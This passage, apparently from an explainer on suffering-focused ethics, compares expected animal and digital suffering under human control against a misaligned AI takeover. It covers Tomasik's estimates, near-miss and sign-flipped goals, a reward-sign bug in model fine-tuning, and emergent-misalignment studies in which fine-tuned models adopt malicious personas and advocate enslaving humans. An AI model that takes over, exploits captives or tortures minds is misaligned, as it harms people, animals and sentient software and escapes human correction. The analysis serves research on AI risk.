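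Buhler mainly objects to the 65% figure itself, arguing that nothing in Adelstein's essay or elsewhere makes it more reasonable than 37%, which would reverse the verdict. Adelstein explains the considerations on each side, but the number depends on how much weight each one gets, and nobody can fully explain that judgement. We might trust a doctor's hunch about a diagnosis because the doctor has seen many earlier hunches proved right or wrong, but nobody has seen predictions about insect numbers a million years ahead tested in that way.

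This objection applies equally to the 37% figure. Buhler does not offer that figure as a better estimate, and anyone who used it to argue that a takeover would be good for animals would be relying on the same kind of guess. Adelstein could reply that people have to act under uncertainty and that a rough judgement based on fossils and ecology is better than none. That is a fair defence of making the estimate, but it gives little reason to think the estimate is on the correct side of 50%.

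Even if the 65% estimate were reliable, it would not show which future had less expected suffering. If humans had a 65% chance of preventing 10 units of wild suffering and a 35% chance of adding 20, they would add half a unit on average (7 − 6.5). Adelstein guesses that humans' expected effect is good, but acknowledges great uncertainty about it.

Someone who is unsure whether wild lives are good also cannot combine the side-effect route with the claim that existence benefits wild animals, because the two require opposite predictions about how many wild animals there would be under human control. The side-effect route works if wild lives are bad and there would be fewer of them under human control than after a takeover. The existence route works if wild lives are good and there would be more of them under human control.

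### How much would wild animals have to gain?

Suppose human control would add 100 units of farmed suffering compared with a takeover, and wild animals would suffer 10,000 units if the AI left nature alone. These numbers are invented. The table shows how total animal suffering under human control would differ from the total after a takeover.

| Wild suffering under human control | Change in wild suffering | Added farmed suffering | Total change |
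|---|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| The same | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 0.5% lower | −50 | +100 | +50 |
| 1% lower | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| 2% lower | −200 | +100 | −100 |

The comparison reverses at a 1% reduction in wild suffering because the added farmed suffering equals 1% of the wild total. If the wild total were only 1,000 units, people would have to reduce it by more than 10% to outweigh the added farmed suffering.

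Buhler warns against assuming that wild animals must decide the result because there are so many of them. The result depends on how many animals people affect and by how much. A takeover that ended farming would remove all of the suffering on farms, while people could probably relieve only a small part of the suffering in nature. That is correct, but the table shows that even this small part could outweigh all of the suffering on farms.

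The size of the change in wild animal suffering needed to offset all farming depends on the ratio of wild to farmed suffering, and estimates of that ratio differ enormously. A reader of *Wild animal welfare scenarios for AI doom* put the scale of wild animals' welfare at 50.8 million times that of humans and farmed animals' at 4.64 times. On those figures, wild animals would matter about 11 million times as much as farmed ones, and a change of one part in 11 million would offset all farming. By contrast, O'Brien's deliberately low estimate of wild suffering makes farmed suffering more than 800 times as large in a single year, so even abolishing wild suffering would not make up for that year's farming.

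The answer depends largely on whether very small animals can suffer. *Human extinction's impact* suggests that if only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates such as octopuses can suffer, the suffering humans cause could be a larger concern than suffering in the wild. If dust mites and copepods can suffer too, wild animals probably matter more, but it is unclear whether people are raising or lowering the numbers of these tiny animals.

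The result also depends on how long the effects last, as in O'Brien's calculation. Adelstein estimates that there are 10^18 insects alive and assumes that people will reduce their number by 1% for a million years. That would prevent 10^22 years of insect life, but a 1% increase would add just as much. For someone who gives insects moral weight, the human effect on wild animals is therefore likely to be large enough to outweigh farming, and most of the uncertainty is about its direction.

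### Does the biosphere survive?

*Wild animal welfare scenarios for AI doom*, a 2023 Forum post, shows that the effect of a takeover on wild animals depends on whether it kills them. If the AI destroys the biosphere, we should compare wild animals' lives under human control with no lives. If the biosphere survives, we should compare their lives with and without humans in charge. The table adapts the post's scheme and leaves out farmed animals and the pain of the takeover itself.

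| Wild lives under human control would be | Takeover destroys the biosphere | Takeover leaves the biosphere alone |
|---|---|---|
| Good, and better than without humans | Worse for wild animals | Worse |
| Good, but worse than without humans | Worse | Better |
| Bad, but better than without humans | Better | Worse |
| Bad, and worse than without humans | Better | Better |

Half of the entries favour the takeover, but this doesn't imply a 50% chance that it would leave animals better off, since some combinations may be much more likely than others. The third row shows how much the fate of the biosphere can matter. Suppose people would reduce disease among wild animals, raising their total welfare from −10 to −4. An AI that destroyed the biosphere would raise it to 0, while one that disempowered humans and ignored nature would leave it at −10.

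A takeover that destroyed the biosphere would also end animal farming. A strong negative utilitarian who considered only animals on Earth would prefer it to any long human-controlled future with animals in it. Someone who weighs happiness against suffering and thinks most wild lives are good might prefer human control.

If the biosphere survives and farming ends, whether animals are better off depends on how humans would have helped or harmed wild animals. The benefit of ending farming has to be weighed against any reduction in wild suffering that humans would have brought about. Buhler thinks nobody can yet make this comparison with any confidence. It is even harder if the AI stays active, because wild animals' lives today would then be a poor guide to their lives under its rule.

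## Could a misaligned AI cause more suffering than humans would?

Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that an AI that destroyed biological life would probably go on to create a great deal of digital life, some of which might suffer. He therefore doubts the popular picture of an AI takeover, in which the AI kills every person and animal on Earth, mines other planets for material, and leaves nothing behind that could suffer.

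The main reply to anyone who would welcome a takeover for the sake of animals is that a misaligned AI could cause more suffering than humans would. The farms and forests discussed in the last two sections are on one planet, but an AI could build on a great many, and so could humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that space colonisation could produce suffering on a cosmic scale whether people or misaligned AIs carry it out. Those who would welcome a takeover and those who would not therefore disagree about whether humans or AIs would cause more suffering.

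### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

An AI could cause suffering without being cruel. DiGiovanni distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some large goal, from agential ones, in which someone does harm on purpose. Factory farming already causes suffering as a side effect of producing cheap meat.

An AI that wanted to cover other planets with factories would need robots that can cope with unfamiliar ground. Sotala and Gloor note that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. The AI might therefore build robots that feel pain if this made them work most efficiently. Tomasik similarly thinks robots might feel something like stress or fear if they avoided danger in roughly the way animals do. The AI could switch off a robot's fear of injury when it wanted the robot to sacrifice itself, but the robot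 might still be distressed at leaving its task unfinished.

Evolution's use of pain is weak evidence about what an engineer would do, since engineers can solve the same problem differently, as they did when they built aircraft that don't flap their wings. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving from good states to better ones without ever feeling bad. But an AI that did not care about suffering would choose this design only if it worked at least as well and needed no more resources.

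The robots might also have little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, in which negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers, and supplied everything they needed for their tasks, might have a use for fear but not for joy. This argument depends on one psychological theory, and robots that had to learn new skills might still benefit from enjoying it.

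Suffering subroutines could exist on a much smaller scale, inside the AI's own software. For example, one component might search for plans while another signals that each plan has failed. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI could create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, there would be fewer. An AI that ran 10^15 simple processes and a million with self-models would have about a billion times as many potential sufferers on the first view as on the second.

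An AI could also cause suffering by running simulations to learn things. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are, which could repeat the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik suspects that rough models would often be too inaccurate to replace detailed simulations. He cites the scientist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step.

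People might do all of these things too, but empathy would give them some reason to hold back. Humans feel empathy partly because their ancestors had to raise children and cooperate with one another. An AI has no such history, and one that had defeated all its rivals would have nobody it needed to cooperate with. If painless robots used 1% more energy than robots that suffered, a human government might still build the painless ones, but an indifferent AI would not.

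Human control does not guarantee such concern, though. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI built to care only about humans could ignore the suffering of its own subroutines and of the animals in its simulations. Even an AI that aimed to maximise happiness minus suffering might accept suffering in order to colonise space sooner. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this literally might launch robots that suffer instead of waiting for a better design. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues more generally that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in society's moral blind spots.

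### Which mechanisms require digital minds to feel?

These mechanisms can cause suffering only if the things the AI in charge builds, runs or keeps can feel. The AI itself does not need to feel anything.

| Mechanism | Who would suffer | What must be able to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | Components of the AI's software | Partial and perhaps very simple digital processes |
| Worker robots | The robots | Machines with control systems somewhat like an animal's |
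| Simulations of brains and ecosystems | The simulated people and animals | Detailed digital copies of brains |
| Experiments on new kinds of mind | The minds that the AI designs | Digital minds that may be unlike any animal's |
| Experiments on captives | Humans and animals | Only living bodies |

A person could accept some rows and reject others. A detailed copy of a brain would do everything the brain does, so there is a fairly strong case that it would feel what the brain feels. The case is weaker for a subroutine that flags failed plans, which may have almost nothing in common with a brain. If no computer can support feelings, only the captives could suffer, and a takeover that quickly killed every animal would look much better to someone who wants to minimise suffering.

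If digital minds can suffer, however, both futures could contain more suffering. Let *A* be the extra animal suffering under human control, and let *H* and *M* be the digital suffering that humans and a misaligned AI, respectively, would cause if digital minds can suffer. If *p* is the probability that they can, a takeover leads to more expected suffering when *p*(*M* − *H*) is greater than *A*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 2,000 for *H* and 3,000 for *M*, a takeover is worse if *p* is above 10%. But if *M* were 2,000 or less, a takeover would be better whatever the value of *p*. The case against takeover therefore requires showing both that digital minds might suffer and that an AI would probably cause more of this suffering than humans would.

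### Tomasik's comparison

Tomasik tried to compare the two by listing the main sources of suffering from a typical rogue AI and from a "human-inspired AI", which acts on human values. The numbers, which Tomasik calls made up, are in arbitrary units. A minus sign means suffering, and a plus sign means suffering prevented. The totals are the sums of the rows.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
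|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and other scientific investigations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not listed |
| Unforeseen ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | not listed | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | not listed | −3 |
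| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy might lead to kinder software, but Tomasik still gives humans the worse score for subroutines because human values are varied and satisfying them takes constant computation. In the usual toy example, a rogue AI's only goal is to make paperclips, which need no further computation once they exist. Humans score better on experiments because people already try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. The strange projects include an AI using all available resources to search for some trick of physics that would achieve its goal to an astronomical degree.

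The human-inspired AI comes out worse by 18.2 units, which is less than a tenth of either total. The next table shows how easily the ranking reverses when the estimates change.

| Change | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI | Less suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −210 | −228.2 | Rogue |
| Valued simulations at −80 instead of −100 | −210 | −208.2 | Human-inspired |
| Rogue AI's experiments at −100 instead of −80 | −230 | −228.2 | Human-inspired |
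| Both wild-animal rows removed | −210 | −225 | Rogue |
| Larger-universe row removed from both | −110 | −158.2 | Rogue |
| Rogue AI wants less of something, not more | −60 | −228.2 | Rogue |

Human values score worse mainly because of the row for simulations that people value for their own sake. Tomasik does not expect most of these to contain intense suffering, but he puts the row at −100 because people might run vast numbers of them and some might be horrific. A 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0 would also average −100. Someone who thought future societies would ban games with conscious victims might put this row at −10, and the human-inspired total would then be −138.2, far better than the rogue AI's.

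The last row of the second table covers AIs with goals such as eliminating cancer. Such an AI would want a smaller universe because it could contain less cancer, so Tomasik changes its −100 to about +50. He guesses that these AIs are less common than those that want more of something. If one rogue AI in ten were like this, the average rogue total would be −195.

Wild animals hardly matter in this comparison. Their two rows total 3.2 units, and animals living in preserved nature contribute only 0.2 of that, one five-hundredth of the figure for valued simulations. Whether people raise or lower insect numbers could therefore change the result only if the totals were otherwise nearly equal. For example, with valued simulations at −80, doubling the two wild-animal rows would make the human-inspired AI worse again. Farmed animals have no row. But someone who doubted that digital minds could suffer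 would have to remove most of the other rows, and real animals would then matter a great deal.

Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he left out might outweigh everything else. He discusses a near miss, in which an AI is only slightly misaligned, but gives it no number. He later wrote an essay warning that such an AI might cause far more suffering than a completely misaligned one. The difference of 18.2 units is between made-up totals and isn't reliable. The lists are more useful for helping people who rank the futures differently find which rows they disagree about.

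### Empathy, sadism and carelessness

In Tomasik's estimates, humans' greater empathy gives them a 20-unit advantage on experiments, but sadism offsets 15 units of that. The much larger figure for valued simulations comes mostly from people wanting things they consider good or harmless. Tomasik imagines a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling are eating insects. If the insects can feel, the simulation includes their suffering, though none of the guests thinks about it.

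Video games are a more familiar example. Sotala and Gloor note that a player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. If a billion people each played a game with 1,000 conscious opponents, there would be a trillion victims, more than a hundred times the human population. Most players would presumably not want to hurt anyone, and many might not know that their opponents could feel.

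Deliberate cruelty could also grow under human control. The Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today want criminals to suffer severely. Future technology could keep prisoners alive to be tortured indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI whose makers told it to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy and to make no rules about what happens there. If one in 10,000 of the 8 billion owners were a sadist, sadists would run 800,000 of these places. A misaligned AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to create such places, although it might torture minds to extort a rival AI.

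Sotala and Gloor draw a more hopeful view from an essay by Ben West, that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people put up with cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, so better technology could make much of it unnecessary, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. This is plausible for work and food but less reassuring for games, and West accepts that efficiency could also produce game worlds full of conscious characters.

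The researcher Carl Shulman has offered another reason for optimism. Civilisations might one day use resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take about the same amount of energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Suppose humans spent 10 units of energy on intense happiness and 1 on intense suffering, while a misaligned AI spent nothing on either. A classical utilitarian would prefer the human future, but a strong negative utilitarian would prefer the AI future because they give no weight to the happiness.

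Competition might also lead people to cause suffering that almost nobody wants. Bostrom imagines an economy made up mostly of uploaded minds that work constantly. If anxious uploads were more productive than contented ones, a company that treated its uploads well could go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide. An AI with no rivals would not face this pressure, but it would also have no reason of its own to protect its workers. Humans would need to want to protect these minds and have institutions strong enough to enforce that protection.

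### Would a machine civilisation need to feel anything?

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that a superintelligence might find it more efficient to get rid of consciousness. In humans, consciousness goes along with new tasks that require attention. An experienced driver on a familiar road, for example, can leave much of the work to unconscious processing. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might do nearly all of its work unconsciously.

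Tomasik rejects part of this argument. Schneider treats a search through vast databases as unconscious processing, but Tomasik thinks it could resemble what a conscious brain does when it draws on many regions to answer a question. He is more sympathetic to the idea that mature factories would need little consciousness. Setting up a factory on a new planet takes flexible intelligence, since each planet is different. Once the factory is running, simple machines could repeat the same movements while a few intelligent robots supervise them. The machines would face no hunger or predators and few accidents.

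If this is right, workers would suffer mostly at the edge of the AI's territory, where building was still going on. If an AI controlled 1,000 planets and had finished building on 990 of them, only the other 10 would need many flexible workers. But Tomasik expects the AI to still devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and to planning for threats such as an alien invasion. Schneider's argument therefore reduces the −20 for subroutines more than the −80 for experiments.

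Limits on computing might reduce the suffering from experiments. Simulating a planet exactly, down to its basic physics, would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI with a billion planets could simulate at most about a billion others this way. To simulate more, it would have to use simpler models. Ecologists already use very coarse ones, which might record only the number of rabbits in a valley without simulating any rabbit that could suffer. However, Tomasik suggests that an AI might model most of a planet roughly and simulate only important structures in detail, such as the cells of any organisms that appeared. If those structures included brains, the AI would still be simulating the parts that might suffer.

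These arguments support takeover more than human control. People value novelty, and many want a future full of rich and varied experiences. Tomasik points out that a human-controlled future might therefore contain far more sentience than one full of paperclip factories. Most of those experiences might be good, but a strong negative utilitarian would care only about the bad ones.

### Would a weaker superintelligence be worse?

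How a misaligned AI treats humans and animals may depend on how capable it is. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if an artificial superintelligence (ASI) defeats humanity, it would probably cause more suffering if it were barely superhuman than if it were far more capable.

One reason is speed. A very capable AI might kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening, whereas a weaker one might have to fight a long war with cruder weapons.

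The post gives more weight to what happens to the survivors. People farm animals because they cannot yet make meat, leather and similar products as cheaply without them. They also breed dogs into shapes that cause chronic pain, because they want companionship that machines cannot provide. A weak AI might use humans in a similar way, as workers or as subjects for research on human behaviour. Its training might also have given it a distorted interest in something like human company. A stronger AI could build substitutes for all of these and would have no use for real people.

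The analogy with farming is good, but greater capability has not always helped animals. Humans have become much more capable since 1800, and the number of farmed animals has risen enormously. The post's claim holds only if an AI passes quickly through the stage at which it can exploit living things on a large scale but cannot yet replace them. The AI's substitutes for humans might also be able to suffer, as the post acknowledges in a footnote.

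One reader raised the case of an AI that actively wanted humans to suffer. The reply in the comments was that the AI's strength would make little difference, because a weak AI would grow into a strong one and the earlier period would be negligible by comparison. The same point limits the original argument. Suppose a weak AI's war and its use of captives caused 500 units of suffering, and a strong AI's swift victory caused 10. If both then built the same civilisation, with a million units of digital suffering, the totals would be 1,000,500 and 1,000,010, a difference of about 0.05%. The AI's initial weakness would matter greatly only if the later civilisation contained little suffering, or if habits from the early period became permanent.

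The post also accepts that a weak AI might fail and warn people in time to prevent a worse disaster, but its argument covers only successful takeovers. Even then, human captivity may be unlikely. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* presents several arguments that misalignment is much more likely to mean "mere extinction" for people now alive than an s-risk, although it treats the overall probability as uncertain. However, an AI that killed us all could still create digital minds that suffer.

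### Barnett's challenge to utilitarians

Some people who care about happiness as well as suffering also doubt that a misaligned AI would be worse than humans. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer AIs that share human preferences. Total utilitarians care about how much well-being there is, regardless of whether it belongs to humans or machines.

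Barnett considers two ways in which aligned AI could still be better. The first is that it might be more likely to be conscious. He sees little reason to expect this, because developers would probably train aligned and misaligned AIs on much the same data. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both octopuses and humans are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once.

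The other argument is that aligned AI would be more likely to fill the universe with happy minds because some humans want this. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and when humans create conscious beings other than children, they mostly do it to use them, as with farmed animals. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing what they buy were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were cheaper to run, and the same would largely be true if the customers were misaligned AIs.

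A critic in the comments replied that by-products of this kind would hardly matter, because someone who deliberately uses computers to create good lives could produce far more value than a factory that happens to employ conscious workers. Suppose 10% of people, by wealth, care about creating good lives, while the other 90% want status. The 90% might bid for beautiful land on Earth or the best-looking stars, leaving most of the universe's computing power for the 10% to buy cheaply. A small altruistic minority could then shape most of the future. Barnett answered that misaligned AIs, having learned moral ideas from human writing, might be more utilitarian than humans.

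Barnett's *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. One reader objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse. Another reader objected that people share genes and culture with their descendants, so the next human generation will probably care about similar things, while an AI may not. A separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, calls the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

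We know something about humans, so not knowing what an AI would value does not make the two equal in expected value. For a suffering-focused person, the evidence about humans is mixed, because they are the only species known to campaign against the suffering of other species and the only one that runs factory farms.

Barnett's reasons for optimism can also be reasons for worry, because if consciousness arises easily in complex machines, a civilisation of AIs could contain many minds that suffer. Suppose humans would create a future with 900 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, while a misaligned AI would create ten times as many minds with happiness and suffering in the same proportions, giving 9,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would value the human future at 800 and the AI's at 8,000, and would strongly prefer the takeover. A strong negative utilitarian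 would strongly prefer human control, because the AI's future contains ten times as much suffering.

The critic's point about deliberate effort also applies to suffering. If beings who set out to create good lives would have far more effect than by-products do, a few people who set out to torture minds might too, and so might a few who worked to stop them. Subroutines and worker robots would then matter less than Tomasik's comparison suggests, and the motives of whoever controlled the computers would matter more.

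Barnett grants that someone could consistently argue for delaying AI because misaligned AI would cause immense suffering, but he objects that the usual case for delay does not rely on this argument. Someone with suffering-focused values who makes this argument would also need to show that humans would cause less suffering, including through games, experiments and sadism.

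## Does bringing AI closer to human values reduce the risk of extreme suffering?

Some suffering-focused writers doubt that an AI would cause less suffering the closer it came to human values, because an almost aligned AI might cause more suffering than one that was fully aligned or one that was completely indifferent, such as an AI that cares only about paperclips. They call an AI a near miss if its goals are close to human values but differ in a way that produces great suffering.

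### How an almost-aligned AI could go wrong

Tomasik imagines an AI whose designers want it to create huge numbers of simulated human lives. The AI creates them but leaves out some detail to save computing power. The simulated people then develop mental disorders, or go mad in surroundings that human minds cannot cope with.

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would almost certainly not fill the universe with miserable simulated people by mistake, because it would have no reason to create people. If humans still controlled an AI that did create them, they would probably notice the misery and fix the problem. Tomasik therefore suggests that the risk may peak in a "middle ground", where safety research has made an AI's goals human enough for it to create human-like minds, but nobody can switch it off.

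In a later essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this case MisconfiguredMinds and adds a worse one, SignFlip. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect mathematical description of human values, *V*, and people tell it to maximise *V*. An error reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −*V* and makes the universe as bad as it can be by human standards. Suffering would be far denser than in MisconfiguredMinds, where it is only a by-product.

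People already make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, staff on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked a colleague whether an email to the campaign's chairman was genuine. The colleague meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Either a correct answer or gibberish would have prevented the breach.

Near misses could also happen without any slip. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, worries that people might give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out minds they would later have come to care about, such as insect-like digital minds. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but humans value creating feeling beings, so an AI with human values would be more likely to create them.

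### When more alignment makes things worse

The Reducing Suffering essay compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, which economists use to show that a government would collect no tax at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. The risk of a near miss is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody has brought the AI close to human values. It rises to a peak with some research and falls back to zero if the research is perfect.

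The next table gives an invented example in which a universe of badly made human-like minds would contain 1,000 units of suffering. "Other suffering" comes from sources such as subroutines and experiments, and it falls steadily as the AI becomes more considerate.

| Alignment | Chance that the AI sets out to create human-like minds | Chance that it makes them badly and nobody can correct it | Expected near-miss suffering | Other suffering | Total |
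|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Low | 20% | 90% | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| High | 80% | 20% | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Here even a high level of alignment is worse than none, and only complete alignment is clearly better. Moving from low to medium adds 80 units of suffering, while moving from medium to high removes 180, so the value of further research depends on how much alignment researchers have already achieved. This pattern also depends on how bad a near miss would be. If a near miss caused 100 units instead of 1,000, the totals would be 200, 178, 150, 96 and 40, and every improvement in alignment would reduce suffering.

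An extremely bad near miss could matter even if it were very unlikely. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If the maximum is a million units, an AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most 1 unit, while a SignFlip would add almost a million. Making an AI oppose suffering would then do more harm than good if it carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of a SignFlip. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is true.

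### How likely is a reversed goal?

A small-scale SignFlip has already happened. In 2019 OpenAI was fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further, to write text that people rated highly. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed a penalty related to how natural the text was, and the model kept writing fluent English. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

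In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of this error, one participant estimated a chance of under one in a million that an AI with a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The participant argued that such an AI would probably fail to learn anything useful and that its makers would turn it off, as OpenAI did. After hearing this argument, another participant lowered their estimate of the chance of an outcome worse than death from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, which is still more than 30 times the essay's threshold.

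However, the lower estimate is for a disaster that kills everyone. A true SignFlip would also require the AI's description of human values to be nearly perfect apart from the sign. A third participant pointed out that an AI with a poor description of our values would use us for fuel and building material. On this participant's reasoning, the worst case would be less likely than one in a million.

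The lowest estimate also depends on the assumption that the AI has no knowledge when its training on the reversed goal begins. Developers now train models on text first and shape their behaviour afterwards, so a model is already capable when such an error could occur. The participant who gave the low estimate agreed that the bug would be possible if developers inserted a literal goal into an AI that already had knowledge, but doubted that they would build AI that way. Fine-tuning is more gradual, which gives people time to notice the output getting worse.

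### Near misses in AI trained on human text

Developers do not write a formula for human values into language models, so SignFlip may never occur in its literal form. But the models are trained on human writing, which describes cruelty as well as kindness, and further training can bring out the cruelty. For example, after researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it produced text advocating the enslavement of humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one narrow fault to generally bad behaviour.

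According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk took part in the original study of emergent misalignment and considers malicious personas, the hostile characters a model may adopt, especially worrying for s-risks. This makes sense because an indifferent AI harms others only when that serves some other goal, while an AI with a villain's character might harm them as an end in itself.

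In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced these personas in four openly available models. After they fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned. They then looked for patterns of internal activity that this training had strengthened. Amplifying one such pattern in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, while suppressing another in a misaligned model brought the rate close to 1%.

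Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web pages for text that activated the patterns, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training models on these human-written pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers an AI wrote from the same material did. Human text may therefore teach a model what a villain is like without making it behave like one.

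Other researchers disagree about whether "persona" is the right idea. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) discusses the theory that harmful fine-tuning reinforces malicious traits from a model's earlier training, and finds that different harmful datasets produce distinct personas. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the harmful training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. If this pattern held for much more capable AI, the malice might fade in situations unlike any in its training, such as running a civilisation in space.

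All of these experiments measure what chatbots write, not whether they have a lasting goal of making others suffer. They support the near-miss argument only in part, by showing that slightly faulty training can make a model harmful instead of just useless.

### Does partial alignment bring partial compassion?

An AI that absorbed human values imperfectly might still absorb the horror most people feel at torture. The Reducing Suffering essay suggests that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might know enough to avoid creating people and animals in the worst forms of agony, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip AI would not avoid running painful simulations if it found them useful.

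Whether this makes the near miss better depends on how one weighs suffering. Suppose a near-miss AI creates a trillion mildly depressed minds with 1 unit of suffering each, while a paperclip AI tortures a million minds in experiments, at 1,000 units each. The near miss contains a thousand times as much total suffering, so a strong negative utilitarian who adds up all suffering would prefer the paperclip AI. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering would prefer the near miss.

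A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI would. For these reasons, Tomasik does not think it is obvious that near misses are worse overall. Gloor expects that most AIs with incorrectly specified human values would cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals. The argument that partial alignment is dangerous therefore depends mainly on a few exceptionally bad near misses.

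Concern for animals could make some near misses worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If a cow's suffering counts a tenth as much as a human's, 28 cows count as 2.8 humans. An AI that tried to create happy animals but got their minds wrong could then cause nearly three times as much suffering, by this measure, as one that made the same mistake with people. An AI with negative utilitarian goals would avoid this mistake because it would not try to fill the universe with happy minds, but those goals would not protect against SignFlip.

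### Alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient

DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, concludes that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks.

Alignment is not enough to prevent extreme suffering, because people can intend cruel things, or things that cause suffering they do not care about. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI could punish opponents indefinitely. DiGiovanni cites evidence that sadistic people tend to be manipulative, so they may be unusually good at gaining power.

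Bringing AI closer to human values may not be necessary to reduce the risk of extreme suffering, because a misaligned AI might have little reason to cause it. Preventing s-risks might require shaping only a few of an AI's preferences, such as whether it wants revenge. This could be easier than getting it to share everything that humans value, although nobody yet knows how to do either reliably.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance* (Leighton and Veldran, July 2026) sorts the dangers into three categories. The table gives some of its examples.

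| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Government repression; more efficient factory farming; AI systems that suffer as a by-product |
| Uncontrolled misaligned AI | Exploiting humans as resources; suffering as a side effect of other goals; retaliation; "benevolent" elimination of sentient life |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Locking in the status quo; larger factory farms; more wild-animal suffering; copying lives that contain severe, chronic suffering |

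Leighton and Veldran think that discussions of AI safety have entirely overlooked the last category, an AI that causes suffering by following human values. Such an AI would have no technical fault and, unlike a near miss, would not depart from those values. If its makers saw nothing wrong with farming fish, it might build fish farms on a thousand planets and be working exactly as they hoped.

The authors recommend responsible human control. Control would let people correct an AI with flawed values, but only if they recognised the flaws, and it would also let them misuse the AI. People who give priority to suffering can also disagree about what counts as a disaster. For example, the authors' list of disasters includes the elimination of all sentient life, which a strong negative utilitarian would consider the best possible result once it was over.

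### Conflict and threats between AIs

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should suffering reducers focus on AI* describes conflict as one of many routes to vast suffering, and considers worlds with several powerful AIs as well as worlds with one. Aligning a single AI would not remove the danger of conflict.

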